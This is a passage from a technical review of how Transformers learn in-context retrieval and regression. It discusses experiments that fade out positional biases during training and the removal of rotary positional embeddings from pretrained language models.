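where $\gamma^2$ is the informative token's variance in each direction. For $\gamma^2=0.5$ and ten tokens, the error is 0.47, and always predicting zero gives 0.5. Complete positional information is almost useless here without selection, while selection by content works without any positional information.

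Their proofs replace the softmax with a simpler function applied to each token separately. They prove that this version's error falls to the noise level as the dimension grows, provided that the sequence is short relative to the dimension and $\lambda$ is suitably chosen. They also prove that gradient descent finds $k^*$ and $v^*$, up to a shared change of sign, from almost any starting point in a special set. This set depends on the unknown vectors, so nobody could choose a starting point from it in practice. In experiments, training from random starting points succeeded when they gradually reduced $\lambda$. The model again learned selection last, with $v$ approaching its correct value much sooner than $k$.

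Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* that softmax attention, unlike linear attention, can reach the lowest possible error on this task. They also cover the case where nothing distinguishes the informative token. The best predictor then explains only $1/L$ of the variance for sequences of length $L$, the same fraction that the average of all stored values explains in recall without pairing.

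Other versions of the task do depend on order. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), the informative token is always last, so moving it changes the answer. A task depends on order when a token's position, rather than its content, marks it as the right one. In associative recall, this happens when the key and value are separate tokens, because the value is then identified by its position relative to the key. When they share a token, the key's content is enough to identify the value.

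### Retrieving from the prompt or selecting from the weights

A network can also select something that is not in the prompt at all. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, show this by limiting training to $M$ fixed weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_M$. Every prompt uses one of them, so the network can memorise the vectors and use the examples to decide which one applies. The best such prediction uses the weighted average

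$$\hat w=\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m w_m,\qquad p_m\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This is a softmax followed by a weighted sum, as in attention, but the sum runs over vectors stored in the weights instead of tokens in the prompt.

The alternative is ridge regression, which is least squares with a small correction for noise:

$$\hat w=\Big(\sum_j x_jx_j^\top+\sigma^2I\Big)^{-1}\sum_j y_jx_j .$$

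Selection and ridge regression can make very different predictions from the same prompt. Suppose a network has memorised the vectors (2, 3) and (1, 1), and the prompt contains one example, (1, 0) → 2. With the paper's noise variance of 0.125, selection gives the first vector a weight of 0.98. If (2, 3) is the true vector, the correct answer for the query (2, 1) is 7. Selection predicts 6.93, while ridge regression predicts 3.56 because the example gives no information about the second coordinate. If the true vector were instead (2, −1), which is not in memory, the correct answer would be 3, but selection would still predict 6.93.

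Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers on prompts of 16 examples with eight-dimensional inputs. Networks trained on up to 128 vectors ended close to selection, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between.

The networks trained on 16 to 128 vectors first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Their error on new vectors fell and later rose again. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between ridge regression, which is simpler, and selection, which is more accurate on the training vectors. Their complexity estimates mostly support this explanation. The complexity of the selecting networks grew with the number of training vectors and passed that of ridge regression at about the number where this reversal first appeared. But it levelled off above 32 vectors, so the networks trained on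 more vectors than that may have only partly approximated selection.

A network's low error on functions it saw in training doesn't prove that it has learned regression, and whether it has may change during training. The obvious check is to test it on new weight vectors, as Garg and colleagues did.

Recall needs a similar check, because a network can memorise any pair that stays the same across prompts. Some tasks deliberately require information from both the prompt and the weights. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the prompt contains subjects and answers that share a hidden relation, and the network must supply the answer for a new subject from its stored knowledge. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also studies models that must infer from examples which kind of fact to supply. For instance, the examples in "France, Paris,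 Japan, Tokyo, Italy" indicate that the answer is a capital, but "Rome" has to come from the weights, because it isn't in the prompt for an induction head to copy.

Daniels and colleagues found a related difference in OLMo-2 7B, a large language model. They gave its training checkpoints two examples of Spanish sentences translated into English, with the uninformative labels "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the first token of the next translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. When they changed the labels to "Spanish:" and "English:", the gap disappeared. Before the jump, the model could already begin a translation, but it could not yet learn from the prompt that a translation should follow "Y:".

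### Six tests

These experiments suggest several ways to test whether a network relies on order, pairing or stored knowledge. Some of the results below are measurements, and others are inferences from the task definitions.

**Reordering whole examples** leaves the correct answers in regression and recall unchanged, but Markov induction has no separate examples to move. Moving the first two tokens of "d a f c a" behind the next two gives "f c d a a", which changes the answer from "f" to "a". This test therefore separates Markov induction from the other two tasks but does not separate regression from recall. Even when the correct answer stays the same, a causal network's predictions may change, and the size of the change shows how much order affects them. Daniels and colleagues found, for example, that the first prediction after a label was more accurate if the relevant system had appeared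 earlier in the prompt.

**Swapping the outputs of two examples** gives a clearer contrast. In the recall prompt "a 1 b 3 c 2 b", swapping 1 and 2 leaves the answer at 3, because neither belongs to the queried key. In regression, almost any swap changes the answer, as in the earlier prompt where it went from 7 to 8. If a regression network's predictions stay the same after every swap, the network is not using the pairing, and sums alone could explain only $1/d$ of the variance.

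Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how altering the examples in a prompt affects language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The examples are sentences labeled with invented words, such as "foo" for pleasant and "bar" for unpleasant. Each prompt's score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In prompts with six examples, replacing one sentence with another of the opposite class while keeping its label lowered the score by 2.87. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the score by only 0.08. The change of class acted mainly through the attention keys at the label tokens, while exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt acted through the values. The models had therefore stored the class of each sentence as a key at the label that followed it, much as an induction circuit stores information about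 each token at the token that follows it.

One test puts each input and its output in a single token. If a network succeeds with these paired tokens but fails when inputs and outputs are separate tokens, it has difficulty matching inputs with outputs. For Markov induction, combining each token with its predecessor would supply the information that a previous-token head otherwise provides, so success would show only that the network can match and copy.

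One test uses keys the network did not see in training. Regression prompts with Gaussian inputs include this test automatically, because every input is new. In recall, an unseen key is a token whose embedding has not been trained. A network that compares tokens by a general rule could still match two copies of it, while one that has learned a separate match for each familiar key would fail. The values should still be familiar, because otherwise the network might find the right position but be unable to output the answer. Wibisono and Wang's score of 0 on unfamiliar first tokens could reflect a failure to match or a failure to output, because those tokens were also the answers.

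One test is to increase the number of stored pairs. In a network with a fixed-size memory, adding keys eventually overloads recall, but adding examples does not overload regression. If a Transformer fails, the cause is more likely to be attention that is not sharp enough or positions beyond the training length. Yang and colleagues trained on sequences of 32 tokens and found that recall accuracy fell to 0.26 at 120 tokens. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports that a modified form of attention avoided such a drop, with almost perfect recall on problems of size 4,096 after training only on size 8. Experimenters should vary the number of different keys separately from the length, because a long prompt may only repeat a few keys.

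**Training without the prior at several depths and budgets** gives stronger evidence than a single failed run. Daniels and colleagues observed a late and sudden improvement, so stopping early could have been misleading. After 10 million prompts, their network could continue a recalled system but showed almost no sign of being able to use the system's label.

The table applies each test to the three tasks. The measured results in the last row are for separate tokens or for the setup of the named experiment, unless a cell gives another format.

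| Test | Linear regression | Associative recall | Markov induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder whole examples | Inferred: same answer | Inferred: same answer | Inferred: answer can change, because pairs overlap |
| Break the pairing | Inferred: almost any swap changes the answer | Inferred: only swaps involving the queried key matter. Measured: replacing that key cut the right answer's probability from 100% to about 5% (Arora and colleagues) | Inferred: only changes to the current token's earlier successor matter |
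| One token per pair | Measured: zero error in 20 dimensions without order information (Lee and colleagues) | Measured: 0.82, about the ceiling, without order information (Lee and colleagues) | Inferred: the network needs only to match and copy |
| Unseen keys | Measured: error of 0.0006 on new inputs after 40 examples (Garg and colleagues) | Inferred: works only if matching follows a general rule | Inferred: as for recall, if the successor is familiar |
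| More stored pairs | Measured: error fell from 0.02 with 20 examples to 0.0006 with 40 (Garg and colleagues) | Measured: accuracy fell to 0.26 at 120 tokens after training at 32 (Yang and colleagues) | Inferred: harder as the number of different successors grows |
| Train without the prior | Measured: learned with two layers and a causal mask, but not with one layer (Xing and colleagues) | Measured: near chance with two and four layers after 3,600 steps (Yang and colleagues), near the ceiling with 4 to 12 layers after 100,000 (Lee and colleagues) | Measured: did not match training with a bias that fades out (Yang and colleagues) |

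The two recall results in the last row appear to conflict. Yang and colleagues' forced-zero networks scored 0.09 on recall with two layers and 0.10 with four. Lee and colleagues' NoPE networks averaged 0.99 on recall with 20 tokens, and that average includes four-layer networks, so few of those can have failed. On regression, Yang and colleagues' forced-zero networks reached an error of 0.072, close to the 0.066 of networks that kept the bias.

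Depth alone therefore can't explain the difference. Width can't either, because Yang and colleagues' four-layer networks were twice as wide as Lee and colleagues'. Training length is a more likely cause, since Lee and colleagues trained for about 28 times as many steps, although the experiments also differ in vocabulary and other settings. To settle the question, an experimenter could train the same network on recall with one, two and four layers, stopping after 3,600, 36,000 and 360,000 steps, in both token formats. With separate tokens, the one-layer network must fail however long it trains. If the deeper networks succeed only in the longer runs, the missing prior mainly slows learning. If they still fail after 360,000 steps but succeed with paired tokens, the obstacle is learning to pair keys with values.

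## Removing a positional bias during and after training

The forced-zero runs that failed at recall were part of a larger experiment, in which Yang and colleagues asked whether a network can learn retrieval with the help of a positional bias and then do without it. They trained the same small Transformer in several ways that differed only in how strongly the bias acted at each step, then tested the networks with the bias switched off.

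### A bias with a gate

Each attention head adds two terms to the usual score between tokens $t$ and $i$:

$$s_{t,i}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}+g_{\text{pos}}\,b_{t-i}+g_{\text{con}}\,\frac{e_t\cdot e_i}{\sqrt{d_e}} .$$

The positional bias $b_{t-i}$ is a learned relative bias, stored in a table indexed by distance. The content bias compares the embeddings of the two tokens, which have dimension $d_e$. Each head has its own gates, $g_{\text{pos}}$ and $g_{\text{con}}$.

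In unforced training, the network learns its gates along with its other weights. In the other versions, the experimenters set the gates and the network learns only the table. Only a gate fixed at exactly 0 removes the bias permanently. A gate fixed above 0 restricts the network very little, because the table can compensate. For example, halving the gate and doubling every table entry leaves all the scores the same.

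The standard network has two layers, four heads per layer, a width of 64 and about 35,000 parameters. It probably has no feed-forward layers, like the small attention-only models in which Olsson and colleagues described induction heads. The attention matrices have $2\times4\times64^2=32{,}768$ entries and the embeddings for the 32-token vocabulary have 2,048, which together account for nearly all of the parameters. Training lasts 3,600 steps with 64 prompts per step.

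Only the positional bias matters on associative recall. Networks with both biases averaged 0.794 accuracy, networks with only the positional one 0.783, and networks with only the content one 0.067. That last figure is about what guessing would give, since a sequence of 32 tokens has room for 15 pairs and a query, and picking one of 15 values at random gives an accuracy of 0.067. When Yang and colleagues took trained networks that had both biases and switched off the content bias, accuracy fell only from 0.794 to 0.791, but switching off the positional bias cut it to 0.073.

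The score of 0.794 was the best of thirteen designs, which included rotary encoding, ALiBi and no encoding at all. The paper does not explain why recall stops there. A network with four layers and about 265,000 parameters did no better, at 0.797, so the limit probably lies in the prompts. Repeated keys could cause it. Suppose each prompt draws 15 keys at random from 32 tokens, with repeats allowed, gives each a random value, and then asks about one of the 15 pairs. Some queries then have two or more stored values, and the network can only guess which one counts. Its best possible accuracy would be about

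$$\frac{1-(31/32)^{15}}{15/32}\approx 0.81 .$$

The paper does not give the sampling rule, so this is a guess. If the guess is right, the best networks had nearly solved the task.

### Eight ways to train the same network

In fade-to-zero training, the gate stays at 0.5 for 600 steps, falls evenly to 0 over the next 450, and stays at 0 for the remaining 2,550. The hard switches use the same two gate values but change between them in a single step. Another control is a finished unforced network trained for 2,550 more steps with its gate at 0, so that it gets as much training without the bias as the faded network.

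| Training path | Accuracy at zero gate | Accuracy at normal gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unforced | 0.095 | 0.772 |
| Forced-zero | 0.091 | 0.088 |
| Fade-to-zero | 0.734 | 0.694 |
| Hard switch at step 600 | 0.097 | 0.102 |
| Hard switch at step 1,050 | 0.293 | 0.367 |
| Unforced, then 2,550 steps at 0 | 0.178 | 0.619 |
| Steady fall from 0.5 to 0 over the whole run | 0.617 | 0.792 |
| Constant gate of 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.164 |

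The last two rows are averages of three runs and the others of five.

The right-hand column gives scores with the "normal" gate, which is the value stored in the gate's own parameter. Unforced training adjusts that parameter, but when the experimenters set the gate themselves, the parameter stays near its starting value, which the paper does not state. A network trained with a constant gate of 0.5 was therefore tested at 0 and at this unknown value, but not at 0.5, so its low scores do not show that it failed to learn. Tested at 0.5, it should do about as well as an unforced network, because a constant gate only rescales the bias table.

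The scores would make sense if the starting value were small. The network whose gate falls steadily finishes training at small gate values and does best at the normal gate, while the network trained with a gate of 0.5 does badly there.

The two most important rows are unforced and fade-to-zero training, which use the same architecture, data and number of steps. With the bias active, the unforced network scores slightly better. With the bias removed, it scores 0.095, while the faded network scores 0.734. Whether the bias can be removed from a trained network therefore depends on how the network was trained, not just on its architecture.

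The hard switches are good evidence that removing the bias gradually matters. A switch at step 600 exposes the network to the bias less than the fade does, and a switch at step 1,050 exposes it more, but both do much worse. Results for the later switch varied a lot between runs (0.293 with a spread of 0.128), so some networks may have partly recovered.

The shape of the fade made little difference as long as it was smooth. Linear, cosine and convex curves gave zero-gate accuracies of 0.749 to 0.764, while lowering the gate in two jumps gave 0.212. A concave curve, which falls fastest at the end, was unstable from run to run, so the last part of the bias may be the hardest to remove. Starting the fade anywhere between steps 400 and 800 gave accuracies of 0.734 to 0.754.

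Lowering the gate slowly is not enough by itself, however. When the gate fell over the whole run, eight times more slowly than in the main schedule, the network reached only 0.617 with the gate at zero, and restoring some bias raised this to 0.792. This network never trained without the bias, so it probably never finished replacing it.

The control that continued training an unforced network scored only 0.178 at zero gate after 2,550 steps without the bias, but 0.619 once the bias was restored. Most of the old mechanism had survived a period in which it was useless. The bias table could hardly have changed, because a gate of 0 also blocks the gradient that would train it.

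This control removes the bias both late and abruptly, so it can't show whether the timing or the abruptness caused the damage. Yang and colleagues don't report a run that fades out the gate of an unforced network after training. That run would be the most relevant for anyone who wants to remove a component from an existing model.

How late the bias is removed may matter too. AdamW, the optimiser used here, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate (0.001) or less at every step. If the table starts near zero, its entries lie between about −0.6 and 0.6 after 600 steps. With a gate of 0.5, the bias can then multiply the attention on the previous token, relative to any other, by at most $e^{0.6}\approx1.8$. After 3,600 steps with a gate near 1, the same calculation allows a factor of more than 1,000. The fade may therefore remove a bias that is still weak, while the unforced network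 has had time to learn to rely on a strong one. Starting the fade at step 2,000 or 3,000 would test this.

In the larger network, fade-to-zero training again reached 0.731 with the gate at zero, while unforced and forced-zero training both scored 0.102. Switching the bias back on in the faded network cut its accuracy to 0.432, because the bias interfered with whatever the network had learned to do without it.

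The paper also states that two other controls, prior dropout and a loss computed under both conditions, did not reproduce the effect. It gives no scores for either, so they add little evidence.

### What the faded network can be doing

A gate of 0 removes the bias, but the network must still have some information about order. Without any, a network of any depth could only guess among the values in the prompt, and 0.734 is far too high for guessing. The information may come from a causal mask, though Yang and colleagues do not state that their network has one.

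If the mask is the only source of positional information, the two-layer network cannot be using the standard induction circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the first step of that circuit as depending on positional embeddings. When the gate is zero, a first-layer attention score depends only on what the two tokens are, so a head attends equally to two copies of the same token and cannot single out the nearest one. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs an induction head without positional encoding, but it uses three layers.

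So the fade would have to make the network learn a different mechanism, such as the running-average one described earlier, and not just move a previous-token head from the bias table into the ordinary weights. Because the running-average mechanism separates late pairs from their rivals only weakly, networks that use it should make most of their mistakes on late pairs, which would be easy to check. If accuracy is the same throughout the prompt, the network may have some other positional signal, in which case a zero gate would not make it a NoPE model.

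Long prompts would be another test of the faded networks. Yang and colleagues call weak performance on long prompts a limitation of the bias-free circuit, but the low score at 120 tokens mentioned earlier came from the ordinary soft-bias network, so it provides little evidence about the faded ones.

They traced how three faded networks developed by taking a snapshot every 300 steps. At each snapshot, they measured each head's attention to the correct value. They also set the gate to zero and measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced a given head's output with its average over the batch.

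| Run | Head with most attention on the correct value | That attention first reaches 0.25 | Head whose removal hurts most | That loss first reaches 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Layer 2, head 1 | Step 1,500 | Layer 1, head 3 | Step 1,200 |
| 1 | Layer 2, head 4 | Step 1,500 | Layer 1, head 1 | Step 1,200 |
| 2 | Layer 2, head 2 | Step 1,500 | Layer 1, head 4 | Step 1,200 |

A different head takes each role in every run, as expected, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. But the network always depends on a head in the first layer, and a head in the second layer always finds the value. Both an induction circuit and the running-average mechanism would look like this, and the traces don't show where the first-layer heads attend.

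Yang and colleagues conclude that the circuit consolidates after the gate has reached zero. The attention measurements support this, because the crossing happened between steps 1,200 and 1,500, after the fade ended at step 1,050. The removal measurements are less clear, because a loss first seen at step 1,200 could have reached the threshold at any time after step 900, when the gate was still above zero. The threshold, a loss of 0.03, is also not much larger than the noise, since an accuracy of 0.5 on 512 test prompts has a standard error of 0.022. It is reassuring, though, that all three runs crossed the threshold at the same snapshot.

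The snapshots do agree with the other results on one point, that the faded network did not yet have a complete bias-free circuit when the bias disappeared. Much of the circuit formed afterwards, which would explain why the run that ended just as its gate reached zero did worse.

### Markov induction and linear regression

Results on Markov induction were much like those on recall. Yang and colleagues tested three repeat probabilities, the lowest being the hardest. After fade-to-zero training, accuracy at zero gate was 0.830 at a repeat probability of 0.2, 0.920 at 0.5 and 0.969 at 0.8. Unforced networks lost far more accuracy when the bias was switched off, especially at 0.2.

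Linear regression behaves differently. These are average squared errors over three runs:

| Training path | Gate when tested | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Unforced | Normal | 0.0656 |
| Unforced | 0 | 0.1296 |
| Forced-zero | 0 | 0.0722 |
| Fade-to-zero | 0 | 0.0646 |

The unforced network depended on its positional bias after training, even though regression can be learned without it. Switching off the bias nearly doubled that network's error, but the network that never had the bias reached an error of 0.0722, only 10% higher than the unforced network with its bias active.

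For example, suppose the query token has to average over the examples and ignore itself. The network could learn to do this through the table, with a large negative entry for distance 0, or through the token's content, because the query is the only token without an output. Either method would work, but a network that used the table would get worse when the table was removed, while one trained without a table would have used content from the start.

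On recall, the two tests agreed. The unforced network failed when the bias was removed after training, and so did the network trained with the bias forced to zero. The regression results show why neither test can safely replace the other.

The regression errors are hard to interpret fully because the paper doesn't report whether each input shares a token with its output, how many dimensions the inputs have, or what error a network would get by always predicting zero. If inputs and outputs share a token, the network doesn't need to pair them, so the success of forced-zero training is what the earlier theory predicts. If they are separate, the result would resemble that of Xing and colleagues, whose two-layer causal network learned regression without positional encodings. The difference between recall and regression in this experiment could therefore be partly due to format. The advantage of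 fade-to-zero over unforced training, 0.0646 against 0.0656, is too small to mean much with three runs.

### The continuation argument

Yang and colleagues use the idea of continuation methods from numerical mathematics to explain why a gradual fade works. These methods solve a hard problem by starting from an easier one and changing it in small steps, correcting the solution after each one. Here the easier problem is recall with the bias, and the gate $g$ controls the change.

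Let $L(\theta,g)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ when the gate is fixed at $g$. Suppose that each value of $g$ has a minimum $\theta^*(g)$ nearby, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. The implicit function theorem then gives the rate at which the minimum moves as the gate changes:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dg}=-H^{-1}A,\qquad H=\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta^2},\qquad A=\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta\,\partial g} .$$

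When the gate changes by $\Delta g$ in one step, the minimum moves by about $|\Delta g|\,\|H^{-1}A\|$. If this distance is small, the weights stay in the region from which gradient descent leads to the new minimum. If it is large, they may fall outside that region. The linear fade changes the gate by 0.5/450, or about 0.0011, at each step, while a hard switch changes it by 0.5 at once.

In a toy example with a single weight $\theta$ and a gate $g$, the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta+g-1)^2$. It is lowest when the total signal $\theta+g$ equals 1, so $\theta^*=1-g$, and the weight must grow from 0.5 to 1 as the gate falls from 0.5 to 0. If the gate fades slowly, the weight can keep up. A hard switch also works here, because the loss has only one minimum and gradient descent will reach it from anywhere. Abrupt removal fails permanently only if there is another region where training can get stuck,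 and the argument rests on the unproven assumption that such a region exists.

They give a separate reason why the unforced network failed when it continued training at zero gate. By the end of unforced training, the network's computation depends on the bias. Setting the gate to 0 then produces a high loss, but the gradient of that loss may hardly point towards a bias-free circuit. The accuracy of 0.619 after the bias was restored fits this explanation, since the weights had evidently not moved far from the old solution.

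The argument is a heuristic about small changes around a minimum that training has already reached, but these networks were still learning at step 600. Yang and colleagues did not measure $H$, $A$ or the size of the region in which gradient descent recovers, so they cannot use the argument to predict which schedules will work.

It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is false as stated. Rotating a head's queries and keys by the same angle leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss is flat in those directions. This can be repaired by ignoring directions that don't affect the network's output. A more serious difficulty is that if the two-layer network has to replace a previous-token head with a different kind of mechanism, there may be no continuous path of minima from one to the other. The traces also show much of the circuit forming after the gate had stopped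 changing, so tracking can be at most part of the explanation.

For regression, the argument is that training can find a good bias-free solution from a random start, so it need not start with an easier problem. For retrieval, Yang and colleagues suggest that when the gate is zero, early gradients are weak and symmetric until some head has learned where to attend. This is consistent with Gelberg and colleagues' proof that, under certain conditions, uneven attention grows slowly at first in NoPE models.

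### Networks that learned recall without the bias

The faded networks did recall at zero gate, so a two-layer network can do it. Forced-zero training searches among the same networks, so it failed to find weights that exist. Training often misses solutions in this way. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared training results with seven theories of what Transformers can compute. They found that predictions of success were much less reliable than predictions of failure, partly because predictions of success often rest on hand-built solutions.

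Whether forced-zero training would find such weights if it had more time is another matter. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, NoPE networks learned recall from separate tokens about as well as networks with positional encodings did. The two sets of runs compare as follows:

| | Yang and colleagues, forced-zero | Lee and colleagues, NoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 or 4 | 4, 8 or 12 |
| Width | 64 or 128 | 64 |
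| Training steps | 3,600 | 100,000 |
| Prompts per step | 64 | 128 |
| Prompts in total | 230,400 | 12.8 million |
| Average recall accuracy | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.79 to 0.99, depending on vocabulary |

As noted earlier, depth alone can't explain the gap. Lee and colleagues also trained for more steps and with batches twice as large, so they used about 56 times as many prompts as Yang and colleagues. They trained on a prediction for each of the 32 examples in a prompt. Yang and colleagues' description of the task suggests, but does not establish, that they trained only on the final query. If so, Lee and colleagues trained on about 1,800 times as many predictions.

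The data may also have made recall easier. Most key-value pairs in Lee and colleagues' prompts appear more than once. If "a" is a key four times in a prompt, its value also appears four times. A network that knows nothing about order could use these counts to rule out many candidate values, which might help it start learning the task long before it can tell which tokens are neighbours. The counts don't help in prompts where every key appears once.

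Other work shows that NoPE models can learn retrieval without this help. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) includes a task in which the model copies a string whose tokens are all different. An induction head is a natural solution, and counting doesn't help. The paper compares models with absolute position vectors to models with no positional encoding, averaging five runs of each that exceeded 0.99 accuracy on strings of up to 50 tokens. Because the averages include only successful runs, they show that NoPE models can learn the task but not how often they do. The search for good NoPE settings was also especially broad.

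Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, report another success on a task where the model copies ten random tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. A causal network with eight layers, a width of 512 and no positional encoding reached high accuracy at the delays it had trained on, and it handled new delays better than networks with ALiBi or rotary encoding. This network is far larger than those of Yang and colleagues, so the result doesn't show what a network with two narrow layers would learn.

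These results show that retrieval does not always need a positional bias during training. Two-layer networks may still need one, or small networks may need one when training is short. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusions to small networks and discrete retrieval tasks, but their statement that forced-zero training fails is based on runs of 3,600 steps. All the evidence about fading comes from their one preprint, with three to five runs per condition.

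The longer forced-zero runs proposed earlier would settle the question. At 64 of the original recall prompts per step, 200,000 steps would match the 12.8 million prompts of the longer experiments. The runs should use many seeds, because some networks may learn much later than others. Separately training the same networks on Lee and colleagues' prompts for only 3,600 steps would show how much of the difference comes from the data.

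If the four-layer networks match the accuracy of the faded ones and the two-layer networks stay near 0.09, then the bias makes up for missing depth, and fading it out leads to a solution that training from scratch does not find.

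## Removing positional embeddings from pretrained language models

Switching off a positional bias late and abruptly left the small recall networks with low accuracy, and thousands of further training steps barely improved it. Pretrained language models recover much better from the same change. Gelberg and colleagues delete the rotary encoding from every layer of a trained model at once, then restore its performance with a fairly short period of further training. They call this procedure DroPE, for dropping positional embeddings.

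Gelberg and colleagues aim to make models work on texts longer than those in training. Rotary encoding rotates each pair of coordinates in a query or key at its own speed. SmolLM, one of the models they use, was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, and 11 of the 32 pairs in each head rotate too slowly to complete a circle over that distance (a calculation from the published settings). On longer texts, these pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. Methods such as YaRN slow the rotations to keep the angles within the training range, but this also distorts the scores between distant tokens that match by content. In Gelberg and colleagues' tests, YaRN kept the model's predictions stable on texts up to twice the training length, but the model did not use information from far back, much as if the beginning of the text had been cut off.

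### Deleting the encoding, then training on

The model first trains with rotary encoding as usual. Gelberg and colleagues then take the rotation out of every attention score, which leaves the plain dot products, and keep all the weights. They continue training this NoPE model on texts of the original length. To use it on texts $s$ times as long, they also multiply the scores by

$$\beta=1+c\ln s .$$

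This sharpens attention, which offsets the softmax's tendency to spread its weight more thinly over more tokens. They choose $c$ (0.412 for one model, 0.103 for another) by minimising the loss on held-out text of the target length. The method therefore needs some long texts for tuning, though not for training.

The controlled comparison uses a 24-layer model with 494 million parameters and texts of 1,024 tokens. Every run lasts 16,000 steps of about a million tokens each. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value is better.

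| Steps with rotary encoding | Steps without | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 21.72 |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 0 | 16,000 | 23.77 |

The model whose positional embeddings were removed caught up with the model that kept them within 2,000 training steps. A model that never had positional embeddings finished with an average loss 0.09 higher.

The run that dropped rotary encoding halfway, at step 8,000, is harder to explain. It finished behind the one that switched at step 14,000, although it had four times as long to adapt. Gelberg and colleagues prove that positional preferences can grow only slowly at the start of NoPE training, but 8,000 steps with rotary encoding should have been enough time to form them. Rotary encoding seems to speed up learning through much of the run, not just at the beginning.

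The learning rate also differed over the last 2,000 steps. In the original run, it falls along a cosine curve from a peak of 0.0003, and by step 14,000 it would be about 4% of that peak if the curve ends at zero. The DroPE phase restarts with a short warm-up to a high peak, listed as 0.001 in the table of settings and 0.0003 in another passage. The comparison does not include a rotary model given the same restart, which might have ended below 21.72.

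### Retrieval beyond the training length

Gelberg and colleagues test retrieval by hiding short statements in a long text. Each gives the "magic number" that belongs to an invented name, and the model must later produce the number. With four names in the text, this is associative recall written as prose. These are success rates in percent at twice the training length, for models with the same training budget:

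| Model | One name queried | Several names queried | All numbers for one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary with YaRN | 0.5 | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| NoPE from the start | 36.2 | 9.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 41.6 | 28.0 | 23.3 |

The third row is the most relevant to the small-model results, because its model learned to retrieve without ever having a positional encoding. On a single query, it scored 5.4 points below the DroPE model, a gap that sampling error could explain with 500 trials per score. So a large enough network with enough training can learn retrieval without an encoding, although this one was much worse than the DroPE model at retrieving several names at once. Some of that difference could come from the DroPE model's sharper attention, because Gelberg and colleagues describe tuning $\beta$ only for the DroPE models.

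They also applied DroPE to existing models. With DroPE, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM found a single hidden number 75% of the time at twice its training length and 52% of the time at eight times that length. With YaRN, its rates were 48% and 12%. The advantage was much smaller on LongBench, a broad collection of long-text tasks, where the average scores were 13.8 with DroPE and 13.1 with YaRN. On three of those tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM averaged 21.5 with DroPE and 18.5 with the best rescaling of its rotary encoding, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 26.1 and 21.9.

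The models also kept their performance on short texts. Across six standard question-answering and reasoning tests, the smaller SmolLM's average score rose from 53.1 to 53.4 and the larger's from 60.25 to 60.62. But the DroPE versions had received billions of tokens of extra training that the originals had not. A fair test of whether removing positional embeddings hurts performance would give the rotary model the same extra training.

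In an online summary, Gelberg and colleagues say that removing positional embeddings takes less than 1% of the pretraining budget for any model. Some of the paper's figures are higher. The smaller SmolLM regained over 95% of its performance after 5 billion tokens, or 0.8% of its original 600 billion, but the complete runs used 30 to 120 billion, or 5% to 20%. The larger SmolLM took 20 billion tokens (2%). Llama 2 also took 20 billion, which Gelberg and colleagues put at 0.5%.

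### Reuse in models with recurrent layers

The developers of Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model, have since used DroPE in a released model. Three quarters of its layers are recurrent and the rest use attention. As Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, report, they removed the rotary encoding near the end of training and then trained on 100 billion tokens of long-context data. They also prepared a version that kept the encoding and used YaRN. RULER, a set of long-text tests that includes hidden-number retrieval, gave these scores:

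| Method | 4k tokens | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

Here both versions had the same long-context training budget, so the comparison is better controlled than the one on SmolLM. Removing the encoding lowered scores by up to 1.6 points on texts of 16k tokens or fewer and raised them by 8.1 points at 64k.

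Shravan (2026) also reused this method in *Reversible Foundations*, removing the positional encoding from a 9-billion-parameter model before growing it to 120 billion. The loss rose by about 0.12 and soon recovered. The work reports no benchmark scores, so it is evidence that training recovered after the removal, but not that the model could still do retrieval.

Both models have recurrent layers, which process tokens in order regardless of changes to the attention layers. Merrill and colleagues suggest that this is why DroPE suits their model. Of the three reports, only the one by Gelberg and colleagues covers models whose layers all use attention.

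### Models that use positional encoding in only some layers

Some designers leave positional encoding out of part of the model from the start. Kimi K3, a large language model, combines attention layers without positional encoding (NoPE layers) with a gated form of linear attention, a recurrent mechanism. Other models pair NoPE layers with sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens.

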